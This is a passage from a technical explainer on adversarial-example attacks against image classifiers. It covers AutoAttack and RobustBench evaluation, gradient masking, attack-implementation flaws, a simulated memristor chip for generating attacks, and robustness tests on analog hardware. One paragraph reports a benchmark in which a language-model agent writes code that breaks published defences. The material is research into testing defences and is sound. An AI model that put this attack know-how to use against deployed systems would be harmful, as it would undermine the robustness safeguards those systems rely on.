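The margin loss deals with a common cause of masking. Suppose that an image of a dog gets scores of 6 for "dog", 4 for "cat" and 1 for "horse". In its basic form, the loss is minus the gap between the correct class and its strongest rival, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores:

−(6 − 4) / (6 − 1) = −0.4

If a designer multiplies every score by 100, the network gives the same answers and this loss is still −0.4. But the softmax probability of "dog" rises from 88% to practically 100%, which makes the gradient of cross-entropy so small that the computer rounds it to zero.

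The table shows the accuracy of four CIFAR-10 networks under each attack, at perturbation budgets of 8/255 or 0.031, which are almost equal. The second network uses a defence by Atzmon and colleagues, and the third uses one by Pang and colleagues.

| Network | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, margin loss | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Original claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
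| Atzmon and colleagues | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
| Pang and colleagues | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| k-winners-take-all | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

The three gradient attacks give nearly the same result on the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. On the other networks, a researcher who chose the wrong attack would have overestimated robustness by a wide margin. FAB found no adversarial examples on the k-winners-take-all network, where the Square Attack was the most effective.

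Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks. For 48 of them, accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper had reported, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases. For the remaining network, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the published figure, which came from 180 restarts of a 200-step PGD attack.

### Counting the passes

AutoAttack stops working on an image once one of its attacks succeeds, so images that survive every attack take the most computation. Each of them goes through 1,000 steps of Auto-PGD and 900 iterations of FAB. An Auto-PGD step takes one forward and one backward pass. Croce and Hein do not give the number of passes for a FAB iteration, but if it also takes at least one of each, the two attacks together take at least 3,800 passes. The Square Attack adds 5,000 forward passes, for a total of at least 8,800 passes per surviving image.

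The single-step network of Wong and colleagues kept 43.21% accuracy under AutoAttack, correctly classifying 4,321 of the 10,000 test images. Testing those images alone took at least 8.2 million attack steps, about eleven times the 0.75 million in the group's six-minute training run. For the best network of Bartoldson and colleagues, testing the images it still classified correctly took at least 14 million attack steps, a very small fraction of the 5 billion used in training. Testing is therefore a large part of the total computation for researchers who train networks with little compute, and a minor part for those seeking record accuracy.

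### RobustBench and the limits of a fixed test

RobustBench, the public ranking of robust networks, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. Its organisers run the test themselves instead of relying on submitted results, with fixed L∞ perturbation budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. They exclude networks that have generally zero gradients, contain random components, or run an optimisation loop before producing an output. These designs often defeat standard attacks without making the network more robust, and no standard test works reliably on all of them.

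The ranking also lists the lowest accuracy that any test has found, and AutoAttack flags results that may be unreliable. Croce and colleagues invite other researchers to submit adaptive attacks, partly to prevent designers from fitting new defences to AutoAttack. Because the test is public and unchanging, designers can keep adjusting a defence until the four known attacks fail.

A fixed test such as AutoAttack can overestimate a defence's robustness. It probably did so for k-winners-take-all, although it correctly showed that the defence was weak. AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 18.50%. With up to twenty times as many queries, the Square Attack alone reduced it to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images. The averaging attack that Tramèr and colleagues designed left 0.16% accuracy, although on a different network with the same defence.

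A different objection is that AutoAttack is too strong. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that simple detectors recognise its images at 8/255 almost perfectly, so the attack would rarely succeed in practice. But AutoAttack is not designed to avoid detection. The ten detectors broken in 2017 suggest that an attacker who knew about the detector and tried to evade it might well succeed.

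### The same attack in different software

Even a well-chosen attack can give misleading results if it is poorly implemented. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks, limiting each to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, enough for 1,000 ordinary attack steps.

They scored each implementation by how close it came to the smallest perturbations that any of the attacks had found. The score comes from a curve of robust accuracy against perturbation budget:

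(R − A) / (R − A*)

Here A is the area under the curve for the implementation, and A* is the area for the best results of all the attacks combined. R is the area that would remain if the attack never succeeded. If R is 0.09, A is 0.05 and A* is 0.03, the score is 67%.

On CIFAR-10 under the L1 norm, the original code for Auto-PGD scored 90.9%, while the version in the ART library scored 26%. The ART version started from five random points by default instead of one, which used up its passes before it could search for smaller perturbations. On ImageNet under the L∞ norm, the original code scored 39.1%, compared with 97% for the version in the AdvLib library. The original code used cross-entropy by default, while AdvLib used the margin loss. Cinà and colleagues also found programming errors that made some attacks crash.

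The comparison used default settings, which many people rely on, so it measures what an inexperienced user would get rather than the best each library can do. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that a network certified with a poor implementation may still be easy to attack. This is a practical concern now that the European AI Act sets robustness requirements for high-risk systems.

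### Computation and design work

Adaptive attacks can take far more computation than AutoAttack. The averaging attack on k-winners-take-all needs 20,000 gradients for each of 100 steps, or 2 million per image. Running it on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take 20 billion gradients, four times as many as attacks needed during the best network's training. Athalye and colleagues argue that a threat model should not artificially limit an attacker's computing power, since making attacks ten times slower does not make a defence more robust. Faster attack steps would let more researchers run such tests.

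Running existing attacks for more steps would not have been enough to break these defences. The 400-step PGD run on k-winners-take-all used at least ten times as many steps as the original evaluation and still did not work reliably, because it followed the wrong gradient. Against the noise detector, more steps towards high confidence would have made the adversarial examples easier to detect. Somebody had to read the paper and the code, guess why existing attacks failed, and write a new loss.

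Researchers have tried to automate part of this work. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a program that combines AutoAttack's components, with the aim of achieving a high success rate in few steps. This saves computation, but a program that only recombines existing attacks cannot produce a new loss function for an unusual defence.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Carlini, Rando and colleagues tested that view in *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) by giving published defences to an agent, a program in which a large language model writes and runs the attack code. The agent broke 75% of defences written as homework-style exercises but only 13% of the real ones. A stronger language model broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences. The real code was evidently much harder to attack,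 but these results show that some adaptive attacks can be automated. Language models have become much better at programming since these results were obtained in March 2025, so the results probably understate what an agent could do now.

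## Hardware simulation: an accelerator built to generate attacks

Most of the computation in adversarial training goes into attack steps, so a chip that performs them faster could make this defence more efficient. Guo and colleagues presented a design for such a chip, A3 (adversarial attack accelerator), at a conference on energy-saving computing in October 2019. They argued that it would make future networks more secure by speeding up the attacks used to train them.

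Guo and colleagues simulated A3 rather than building it. They estimated the power and area of its main parts from published models and wrote a program that simulates how the chip would process an attack. Engineers can use such a simulation to compare designs before paying to manufacture one. The simulated speeds are accurate only if the parts behave as assumed, and those speeds don't show whether the attacks would make a network more robust.

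### How a memristor crossbar multiplies

A memristor is a resistor whose resistance can be set with an electrical pulse and stays set afterwards. A memristor crossbar is a grid of horizontal and vertical wires with a memristor at every crossing. It stores a matrix of weights as conductances (the inverse of resistance) and multiplies a vector by that matrix without moving the weights.

The chip applies the vector's values to the horizontal wires as voltages. By Ohm's law, the current through each memristor is its voltage times its conductance. By Kirchhoff's current law, the currents that flow into the same vertical wire add up, so the total current in column j is

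Iⱼ = V₁g₁ⱼ + V₂g₂ⱼ + … + Vₙgₙⱼ

A CNN computes a weighted sum of this kind whenever it places a filter over a patch of the image. Each of A3's crossbars has 128 rows and 128 columns, and all the columns produce their sums at the same time, so one crossbar performs 16,384 multiplications at once. An ordinary processor has to move the weights from memory to its arithmetic circuits, which takes a lot of energy.

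Conductances cannot be negative, so to allow negative weights, designers usually store each weight as the difference between two cells in separate crossbars. For the two-input network in the first section, with weights (3, −1) and inputs (0.5, 0.2), the positive crossbar stores (3, 0) and the negative one stores (0, 1). Their currents are 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and 1 × 0.2 = 0.2, and the difference is the correct score, 1.3.

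A memristor also has a limited number of distinguishable settings. A3's cells have 16 settings, or 4 bits, and each weight uses two neighbouring cells. A weight of 183, for example, equals 11 × 16 + 7, so one cell stores 11 and the other stores 7. For an input of 3, the two currents are 33 and 21. A digital circuit multiplies the first by 16 and adds the second, which gives 549, or 183 × 3.

The chip stores its inputs and results as digital numbers, so every crossbar needs one kind of converter to turn the input numbers into voltages and another to turn the output currents back into numbers.

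Even one layer can fill several crossbars. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters with 363 weights each. With two cells per weight, the weights form a grid of 363 rows and 192 columns, which takes six crossbars, or twelve if negative weights need a second set. These crossbars process one patch of the image at a time, and the layer has about 3,000 patches. A3 therefore stores several copies of a layer's weights to process several patches at once. Additional crossbars make room for more copies or more layers.

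### Why an attack needs less memory

A3 and the designs it builds on process images in a pipeline, with different layers working on different images in the same cycle. Ordinary training reuses each layer's output to compute the weight gradients, so the chip must keep that output in memory until the error for that image has propagated back to that layer.

Guo and colleagues state this as a rule. In a network with L layers, the output of layer l stays in the buffer for 2(L − l) + 1 cycles. The image needs L − l cycles to reach the last layer and the error needs as many to return, with one more cycle in between. An attack leaves the weights alone, so the chip can discard each output as soon as the next layer has used it, after one cycle. For a network of four layers, the waiting times are:

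| Layer | Cycles in the buffer during training | Cycles in the buffer during an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 16 | 4 |

If a new image enters in every cycle, the buffer has to hold the layer 1 outputs of seven images at once during training, but of only one during an attack. With layers of equal size, training would need four times as much memory as an attack. For L such layers, training stores L² outputs and an attack stores L, so the saving grows with the depth of the network. The saving is larger still in most CNNs, because the first layers usually have the largest outputs and those outputs stay in the buffer longest. Guo and colleagues estimate that, for their benchmark networks, an attack needs less than a tenth of the storage that training does.

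After one cycle, the chip must keep a record of where max(0, z) gave zero, because no error passes back through those positions. This takes only one bit per value instead of the full number. A3's pooling circuit likewise outputs the position of the largest value along with the value itself, so that the error can return to that position.

### Trading memory for crossbars

Guo and colleagues used the saved memory to make room for more crossbars. They compared A3 with PipeLayer, a memristor design for training CNNs that Song and colleagues published in 2017. The A3p version of A3 draws the same power as PipeLayer, and the A3r version has the same area.

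| | PipeLayer | A3p (equal power) | A3r (equal area) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main buffer | 32 MB | 2 MB | 2 MB |
| Input and output registers | 128 KB each | 16 KB each | 16 KB each |
| Crossbars | 16,128 | 17,265 | 27,553 |
| Power | 49.7 W | 49.7 W | 78.5 W |
| Area | 36.8 mm² | 24.0 mm² | 36.8 mm² |

The smaller memory saves about 3.2 watts. A crossbar and its converters use 0.0028 watts, so the saved power can run 1,137 more crossbars, an increase of only 7%. The smaller memory also frees about 14.2 square millimetres. A crossbar and its converters take up about 0.00125 square millimetres, so the freed area can fit 11,425 more crossbars, an increase of 71%.

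The two results differ so much because PipeLayer's main buffer occupies 44% of the chip but uses only 9% of its power. About 65% of the power goes to the converters that turn currents back into numbers, and every new crossbar needs a converter. A3r therefore draws 58% more power than PipeLayer and has to dissipate the extra heat from the same area. A3p instead does slightly more work on a chip about a third smaller.

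### Storing a weight in one crossbar

Two further versions, A3px and A3rx, store each weight in one crossbar instead of two, using a circuit that Guo and colleagues took from a 2014 design by Truong and Min. The circuit adds the same constant to every weight to make them all positive, then subtracts the constant's effect from the result.

Adding a constant of 1 changes the weights (3, −1) to (4, 0). For the inputs (0.5, 0.2), the crossbar gives 4 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.2 = 2. An extra column that contains only the constant gives 1 × (0.5 + 0.2) = 0.7. The difference is again 1.3. All the other columns share this result, so a single extra column replaces a whole second crossbar.

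This nearly doubles the number of weights the chip can hold. Capacity is about 2.1 times PipeLayer's in A3px and 3.4 times in A3rx. It also reduces precision somewhat, because the same 16 settings per cell now have to cover both positive and negative weights.

### The reported speed-ups

Guo and colleagues plot the speed-up over PipeLayer for each benchmark and describe the pattern in words. A3p was only slightly faster than PipeLayer. A3r was faster than A3p on every benchmark, and storing each weight in one crossbar gave a significant further gain. This is the order one would expect from the number of crossbars.

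Extra crossbars can raise the speed by more than their number suggests, because a network that does not fit on the chip has to take turns. Guo and colleagues work through an attack step on three images with a network of four layers, on a chip that can store the weights of only two:

1. In cycles 1 to 4, the three images pass through layers 1 and 2.
2. In cycle 5, the chip overwrites these weights with those of layers 3 and 4.
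3. In cycles 6 to 12, the images pass through layers 3 and 4 and the error starts back.
4. In cycle 13, the chip writes the weights of layers 1 and 2 again.
5. By cycle 15 the error has reached the input, and in cycle 16 the chip updates the perturbation.

If all four layers fitted, the chip would skip both rewrites and the waiting that comes with them, and by the same count the step would take 12 cycles.

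The number of overwrites in the simulation largely mirrored the speed-ups. One version of a traffic-sign network needed overwriting on PipeLayer and A3p, but not on the larger designs. A small MNIST network fit on every design, so its gains must have come from storing more copies of the weights.

The clearest average figure is for power efficiency, the number of operations per second for each watt. In *Fooling AI with AI*, a one-page version from July 2019, Guo, Peng and colleagues report that A3r's power efficiency was on average nearly twice PipeLayer's. A3r also draws 58% more power, so this figure implies that it was about three times as fast. The 71% increase in crossbars cannot explain that by itself. The rest would have to come from fewer overwrites, or from storing weights in single crossbars if the average included that version. The longer paper says only that A3r's average efficiency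 was better than PipeLayer's, and adds that A3r was slightly less efficient on some benchmarks.

### How far to trust the simulation

The comparison between A3 and PipeLayer is more reliable than the absolute speed reported for either design. Guo and colleagues used the same component estimates for both, so an error in a converter's power, for example, affects both in much the same way. They also took A3's cycle time of 50.88 nanoseconds from PipeLayer. It is easy to see why more crossbars speed up an attack, and a reader can check most of the trade-off from the tables with a calculator.

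But some errors would not cancel. The worked example allows one cycle for overwriting the weights, and the paper lists no separate time or energy for it. Ji, Jiang and colleagues (2019), who designed another memristor chip for training CNNs, point out that writing a cell takes more energy than reading it and wears it out. If writing is slower or takes more energy than the simulator assumes, the simulator most underestimates the time or energy used by the designs that overwrite most often. Correcting this would make A3 compare better with PipeLayer but worse with a GPU.

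The effect of analog errors on the attack is also uncertain. Memristors never hold exactly the intended conductance, so the chip would attack a slightly different network from the one in the defender's software. Guo and colleagues argue that attacks tolerate such inaccuracy better than training does. They also observed no effect from the number of bits, but they give no success rates. Several studies treat the mismatch as important. One of them, *Rethinking Non-idealities in Memristive Crossbars for Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2020), even classes an attack computed in software as black-box when the target runs on a simulated crossbar.

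The eight benchmarks are four networks from earlier papers and a modified version of each. The original four are the two traffic-sign networks on which Eykholt and colleagues tested their stickers, a small MNIST network and Inception v3. Only the two versions of Inception v3 are large. The benchmarks don't include the much larger CIFAR-10 networks on which adversarial training uses the most computation, and those would need far more overwriting.

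Guo and colleagues did not compare A3 with a GPU, which a defender deciding whether to buy such a chip would want to do. They chose PipeLayer as the baseline because they considered it the only design of its kind that supported CNN training, and they cite earlier work in which memristor designs outperformed GPUs. But *AtomLayer* (Qiao, Cao and colleagues, 2018) had proposed a memristor accelerator for both training and inference more than a year before their paper, and Ji and colleagues' design appeared in January 2019. AtomLayer processes one layer at a time to avoid the delays of a pipeline. We therefore cannot infer A3's gain over the best training design available in 2019 from its gain over PipeLayer.

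### What came after A3

Nobody appears to have built A3 or a direct successor. Three years after A3, *Accelerating Adversarial Attack using Process-in-Memory Architecture* (Liu, Bavikadi and colleagues, 2022) described another chip for generating attacks, again only in simulation. This chip also performs the calculations inside the memory, but with lookup tables, which store the results of simple operations in advance so the chip can look up an answer instead of calculating it. The simulations showed very short delays and low energy use.

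They wanted speed for a different reason than Guo and colleagues did. Existing methods are too slow for an attacker who has to produce an attack in near real time.

Work on the defender's problem has continued on ordinary GPUs. *Secure and Private Machine Learning in Hardware* (Ganesan, 2024) speeds up adversarial training with 8-bit floating-point numbers, which modern GPUs process faster than longer ones. Such short numbers cover a narrow range, so small values can round to zero. To work within this range, Ganesan's method, EMPATIC, puts similar training images next to each other and computes with the differences between them, which cover a smaller range than the images themselves.

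The method can use differences because most of a network's work is matrix multiplication. For two images x₁ and x₂ and a weight matrix W,

W·x₂ = W·x₁ + W·(x₂ − x₁)

so a program that already has the result for the first image needs only the product for the difference to get the second. Ganesan reports that networks trained in this way were as accurate as those trained with longer numbers. A defender can use this method on hardware that is already on sale and improves with every generation, and a specialised chip has to compete with that.

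### From faster attacks to better defences

Guo and colleagues argue that training on adversarial examples makes networks more robust, but that generating these examples takes too much computation, so a chip that generates them faster, such as A3, leads to more robust networks. The paper tests only A3's speed. It reports no network trained on A3's attacks and no robust accuracy before or after such training.

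Experiments by other groups partly support the first step. Adversarial training with PGD raises robust accuracy, though the network becomes most robust to attacks like those it trained on. A3's main example is RP2, the method behind the stickers on stop signs. RP2 produces one carefully optimised perturbation for a fixed network, but adversarial training needs a quick new perturbation for every image. The same circuits could perform PGD steps, and Guo and colleagues say that their optimisations apply to other attacks, but they did not simulate adversarial training as a whole.

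A3 cannot compute the weight updates that training requires after every batch, though this does not matter when it attacks a fixed network. It lacks the step that calculates weight gradients, and its small buffer no longer holds the layer outputs that this step needs. During training, a second processor would have to update the weights and send them to A3, which would then rewrite its crossbars.

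Mądry and colleagues' seven-step training on CIFAR-10 took about 72 million attack steps. With 128 images in a batch, that is about 80,000 weight updates, each of which would require rewriting the weights throughout the chip. A3 would perform 896 attack steps between rewrites, seven for each image. Larger batches and longer attacks would allow more steps per rewrite. Even so, A3 saves memory by leaving the weights unchanged, and during training they would stay unchanged only for the short time between updates.

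Generating all the examples in advance would avoid the rewriting, but they would then be only transfer attacks on the network in training.

By Bartoldson and colleagues' formula, even without any rewriting, attack steps that required no compute would raise the robust accuracy of their best network by less than two percentage points.

Testing a finished defence suits the chip much better than training does, although Guo and colleagues do not make this argument. The weights stay the same throughout a test, so the chip could write them once and then run millions of attack steps, provided the network fits on it. Analog errors would also matter less, because the tester could check each adversarial example with one forward pass through the original network in software and discard false successes. However, an attack that failed because of analog errors would still make the defence look stronger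 than it is, so the tester would need to repeat failed attacks on a GPU.

Unusual defences would be harder to test on a specialised chip, because researchers can use only the functions that its circuits support, whereas they can change a function on a GPU in a few lines of code. The averaging attack on k-winners-take-all, for example, would benefit from faster steps because it uses 2 million gradients per image. But that defence does not use max(0, z), on which A3's memory saving depends.

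### The limit on the speed-up

Suppose that a chip could perform attack steps inside a training run without any delay for rewriting. The gain would still have a ceiling, because the weight updates take as long as before. Adversarial training with ten attack steps takes 23 units of computation per update, of which the attack accounts for 20. If the chip performs attack steps s times as fast, the whole run becomes faster by a factor of

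23 / (20/s + 3)

This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which the gain from speeding up one part of a job is limited by that part's share of the total. With s = 2, the run takes 10 + 3 = 13 units, so it is 1.8 times as fast. If attack steps took no time at all, 3 units would remain, and the run would be 7.7 times as fast. The maximum speedup is lower for methods that spend a smaller share of their computation on attacks.

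| Training method | Units spent on the attack | Attack steps twice as fast | Attack steps ten times as fast | Attack steps free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ten steps | 20 of 23 | 1.8 times | 4.6 times | 7.7 times |
| PGD, seven steps | 14 of 17 | 1.7 times | 3.9 times | 5.7 times |
| Ten steps with the TRADES loss | 21 of 27 | 1.6 times | 3.3 times | 4.5 times |
| Single step | 2 of 5 | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 1.7 times |

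The time spent rewriting the crossbars would lower these figures. If moving and writing the weights took as long as 2 units of computation, making the attack steps instantaneous would speed up ten-step training by a factor of 4.6 instead of 7.7.

Software and hardware savings also overlap. A defender who switches from ten steps to one has already removed most of the work that the chip would speed up, which is why the last row of the table shows such a small gain.

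A better general-purpose processor also speeds up the weight updates, so it has no such ceiling. To match a processor twice as fast at everything, a chip that only speeds up attacks would have to perform them about 2.4 times as fast, and to match one four times as fast, about 7.3 times as fast. No attack-only chip could match a processor eight times as fast, even if its attack steps took no time. A specialised chip would therefore have to arrive early, or be very cheap, to stay worthwhile as GPUs improve.

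### Who gains from faster attacks

A chip that generates adversarial examples for defenders would also generate them for attackers. How much each side gains depends on how many attack steps it needs and how long those steps currently take.

An attacker who has the network's weights needs very few adversarial images. In 2015, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured 0.08 seconds for a one-step attack on GoogLeNet. At that speed, PGD with 20 steps would take 1.6 seconds per image. A chip ten times as fast would save less than 1.5 seconds per image, which hardly matters to someone who wants to alter a few photographs or print a sticker.

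The defender needs far more computation. Wong and colleagues' six-minute training run performed about 2,000 attack steps a second on one consumer graphics card, including the weight updates. At that rate, the 5 billion attack steps behind Bartoldson and colleagues' best network would take about four weeks. That network is far larger, so the real time on such a card would be much longer. A tenfold speed-up would save this defender weeks at least, before allowing for the ceiling.

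Some attackers would benefit from more speed. Someone who alters live video at 30 frames a second has only 33 milliseconds for each frame, and Liu and colleagues are interested in this kind of case. Such an attacker can already use a universal perturbation instead, though it usually cannot produce a chosen label for every image. More speed would also save money for attackers who want to alter millions of images or who optimise a physical object over many simulated views.

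Faster hardware helps attackers less when they do not know the weights. In a query attack, the target's owner controls how quickly answers arrive and how many the attacker gets, and the attacker's own chip cannot change either. A faster chip could speed up an attack on a substitute network, but the main difficulty there is getting the example to transfer to the target.

On balance, more efficient attack steps should favour defenders, who need far more of them. The advantage is smaller than the difference between an attacker's 20 steps and a defender's 5 billion suggests, because an attacker needs only one perturbation that works, while the defender's extra billions of steps add a few percentage points of robust accuracy. Defenders also benefit only if they have the chip and use it. If a company never trains or tests its network against attacks, an attacker can still break it with an ordinary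 graphics card.

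## Chip experiments: how the hardware changes attacks and defences

Guo and colleagues expected attacks to tolerate the imprecision of memristors. If they are wrong, A3 would give defenders weak attacks. A3 exists only as a simulation, so the evidence comes from other hardware. Some researchers used physical chips, and others used device models, programs that add a chip's expected errors to its calculations. A physical chip also has the errors that a model leaves out, but each experiment covers only one piece of hardware, usually with a small network.

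### How a crossbar distorts its output

A crossbar's output is inexact partly because its memristors are imprecise and partly because the wires and the circuits at their ends have resistance, which reduces the current. *Rethinking Non-idealities in Memristive Crossbars for Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* models both effects. In its device model, the memristors range from 20,000 to 200,000 ohms, and their conductance varies randomly by about 10%. There are another 1,000 ohms at each row's input and each column's output, and the wires add a little more.

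Ignoring the wires, a single 20,000-ohm memristor at 1 volt should pass 50 microamperes, but the extra 2,000 ohms reduce this to 45.5, a loss of 9%. At 200,000 ohms, the current falls from 5 to 4.95 microamperes, a loss of 1%. The largest weights therefore shrink the most. In a full crossbar, many memristors share the same wires, so the errors grow with the size of the grid.

These errors also affect the gradient. If I is the exact output and γ the error, an attack on the crossbar follows the slope of I − γ. In a single layer, an error that is the same for every image does not change this slope. Moderate errors in the weights may not matter either. If a chip stores the weights (3, −1) of the earlier two-input network as (2.7, −1.1), the signs stay the same, so the fast gradient sign method produces the same perturbation. Errors most easily reverse the sign for inputs whose slope is close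 to zero, which contribute least to the attack. In a deep network, however, errors build up from layer to layer and change which values max(0, z) sets to zero, which can alter many slopes at once.

### Attacks made in software and on the crossbar

*Rethinking Non-idealities* uses its device model to compare two kinds of attack on a crossbar, one generated from the exact network in software and the other from the modelled crossbar with its errors. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy VGG8, a small CNN, lost on CIFAR-10 under PGD with a budget of 8/255.

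| Where the network runs | Loss from software-made attack | Loss from crossbar-made attack |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 83.97 | – |
| 16 by 16 crossbars | 75.29 | 71.97 |
| 32 by 32 crossbars | 74.10 | 71.55 |
| 64 by 64 crossbars | 70.58 | 67.38 |

The paper concludes that the crossbar's errors make the network more robust, because the network loses less accuracy under attack. But this loss also shrinks when clean accuracy falls. An attack that reduces accuracy to zero removes 90 points from a network with 90% clean accuracy, but only 75 points if hardware errors have already lowered clean accuracy to 75%. Clean accuracy did fall on the modelled crossbars, and it fell further on larger ones, so at least part of the pattern in the table may come from lower clean accuracy rather than greater robustness.

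The crossbar-made attacks were also weaker than the software-made ones, even though they took the crossbar's errors into account. The exception was the one-step attack, where the two kinds of example were about equally strong. Athalye and colleagues list a white-box attack doing worse than a black-box one as a sign of gradient masking. *Rethinking Non-idealities* attributes the robustness to obscured gradients, but treats this as a benefit.

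A defender with an A3 chip would instead make attacks on imprecise hardware and use them against an exact network. Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020) ran the closest test, also using device models, in *On the Intrinsic Robustness of NVM Crossbars Against Adversarial Attacks*. NVM stands for non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power, as memristors do. They modelled three crossbars whose outputs fell short of the exact values by 7%, 14% and 26% on average.

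A CIFAR-10 network running on the most accurate crossbar kept 17.56% accuracy under PGD at 1/255 when the attack was computed in exact software, and 43.45% when it was computed on the least accurate crossbar. At 2/255, the figures were 0.45% and 6.98%. Large hardware errors therefore made the attacks much weaker, especially at the smaller budget, and a defender who relied on these weaker attacks to test the network would have overestimated its robustness.

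This test differs from A3's situation in two ways. The target was a slightly inaccurate crossbar instead of an exact network, which probably makes little difference. Roy and colleagues also used the crossbar for the forward pass only and calculated the slopes as if the hardware were exact. A3 would carry the error back through crossbars too, which could distort the attack further. An A3 with smaller errors might still produce good attacks, but its designers would have to measure the attacks' success rate.

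### Whether the noise only hides gradients

If a chip's errors protect a network only by misleading the attacker, the protection should shrink once the attacker uses the same hardware. Roy and colleagues tested this on their least accurate crossbar. The table gives the accuracy of their CIFAR-10 network, which classified 92.44% of clean images correctly on exact hardware and 88.34% on the crossbar.

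| Attack | Exact hardware | Crossbar, attacker unaware of it | Crossbar, attacker uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD at 1/255 | 19.64% | 54.98% | 28.84% |
| PGD at 2/255 | 0.51% | 17.22% | 1.87% |
| Transfer from three substitutes at 4/255 | 18.91% | 30.35% | 1.27% |

The crossbar's advantage shrank from 35 percentage points to 9 at 1/255, and from 17 to about 1 at 2/255. The transfer attack became more successful on the crossbar than on exact hardware when the attacker trained the substitutes on the crossbar's outputs. On ImageNet at 1/255, the crossbar's accuracy under PGD fell from 10.30% to 0.80%, compared with 0.40% on exact hardware. Most of the apparent robustness therefore depended on the attacker not accounting for the crossbar.

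High accuracy against an unaware attacker is weak evidence of robustness. In the same comparison, the random resizing defence kept 33.5% accuracy on ImageNet at a perturbation size of 2/255, while the crossbar kept 0.5%. Yet Athalye and colleagues had already reduced the accuracy of random resizing to 0%.

Roy and colleagues point out that chips differ and that manufacturers may not reveal how theirs work, so an attacker may have only a poor model of the target. This makes attacks harder, but it is a form of secrecy, like hiding the network's weights. An attacker who gets the chip, or a good model of it, can overcome most of the difficulty.

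### A test on a physical analog chip

*The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing* (Lammie, Büchel and colleagues, 2024) reported the first test on a physical chip of this type. The chip was IBM's HERMES, which has 64 cores with 256 by 256 cells each. It can hold about 4.2 million weights in phase-change memory, which uses a material whose resistance depends on how much of it is crystalline.

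The experiments used ResNet9, a small CNN, on CIFAR-10. Before being loaded onto the chip, the network was retrained with random noise added to its weights so that it would tolerate the chip's errors. Clean accuracy was 88.42% for the original network in software and 84.31% for the retrained network on the chip.

Their measure, the attack success rate, counts only images that the network classifies correctly before the attack, which largely avoids the problem with subtracting one accuracy from another. When they checked the measure on a software network during training, PGD's success rate stayed between 85% and 87% as clean accuracy rose from 64% to 88%.

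Lammie and colleagues tested PGD, the Square Attack and the one-pixel attack on five versions of the network: the original in software, a version retrained with noise in software, a simulated digital chip with 4-bit weights, a device model of the HERMES chip, and the physical HERMES chip. All three attacks succeeded least often on the physical chip. The paper plots success rates as the number of steps and the size of the change rise together, and does not report the gain in robust accuracy at a fixed budget. Some of the improvement came before the network reached the chip, since retraining made the software version more robust and the simulated 4-bit chip was more robust still.

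Gradient masking cannot directly explain the results for the Square and one-pixel attacks, which do not use gradients. But the researchers made all the adversarial examples for this test on the device model, so some may have failed to transfer to the chip, whose errors were slightly different.

Lammie and colleagues then gave the attacker full access to the chip. To estimate the weights it had actually stored, they sent 2,000 random inputs through each crossbar and calculated the weights that best fit the outputs. They ran each forward pass of PGD on the chip, recorded the inputs to every layer, and computed the gradient in software with the estimated weights. They also ran the one-pixel attack on the chip, and tested both attacks on 1,000 images.

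These attacks worked better on the chip than those made on the device model, but still succeeded less often than attacks on the simulated digital chip, so some robustness remained even against an attacker with detailed knowledge of the hardware. This is better evidence than a test with an unaware attacker, but it does not rule out hidden gradients. The chip's output varies from run to run, and the paper describes no attack that averages the gradient over repeated runs, as Athalye and colleagues did to break randomised defences. Such an attack would be slow on this chip because each step depends on the result of the one before, and the stored conductances would drift while it ran.

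Lammie and colleagues used the device model to help identify which errors protected the network, adjusting different kinds of noise until each reduced clean accuracy by 5 percentage points. Noise added to a crossbar's output protected the network more than noise in its weights. Errors fixed when the chip was programmed protected it as much as errors that changed during use, so the protection does not seem to require continual randomness.

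They expect the protection to weaken as engineers make analog chips more accurate. A designer could keep some noise on purpose, but this would somewhat reduce accuracy on clean inputs.

### Analog hardware and adversarial training

A defender would probably want to combine analog hardware with adversarial training, which is the stronger defence. In *On Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks on NVM Crossbars* (2021), Tao, Roy and colleagues tried this with two of the same device models. On the less accurate crossbar, ordinary networks lost an average of 6.4 percentage points of clean accuracy, and adversarially trained ones lost 10.3. The largest loss was 20.12 points, for a CIFAR-100 network.

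They attribute the larger loss to the weights that adversarial training finds. The loss function curves more sharply around these weights, so a small error in a weight raises the loss further. They also measured individual layers and found that hardware errors distorted the later layers of adversarially trained networks more.

The crossbar improved accuracy under PGD by 5 to 10 points, but only when the attack's budget was larger than the one used in training. Tao and colleagues tested only attackers unaware of the crossbar, so a better-informed attacker might remove much of this gain. The loss of clean accuracy affects every user, even without an attack.

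### Training on an undervolted GPU

In *Faults That Fortify* (August 2026), Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues used imprecise hardware to train the network rather than to run it. They lowered the supply voltage of a physical graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX 3090, but kept its clock speed the same. Transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage, so some calculations do not finish before the next clock cycle begins, which causes occasional errors.

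To measure these errors, they multiplied the same two arrays of numbers a billion times at normal and reduced voltage and compared the results bit by bit. Nearly all the changed bits were in the part of the number that holds its digits, and very few were in the part that sets its scale, so the typical error was tiny. A trained network had almost the same accuracy at both voltages.

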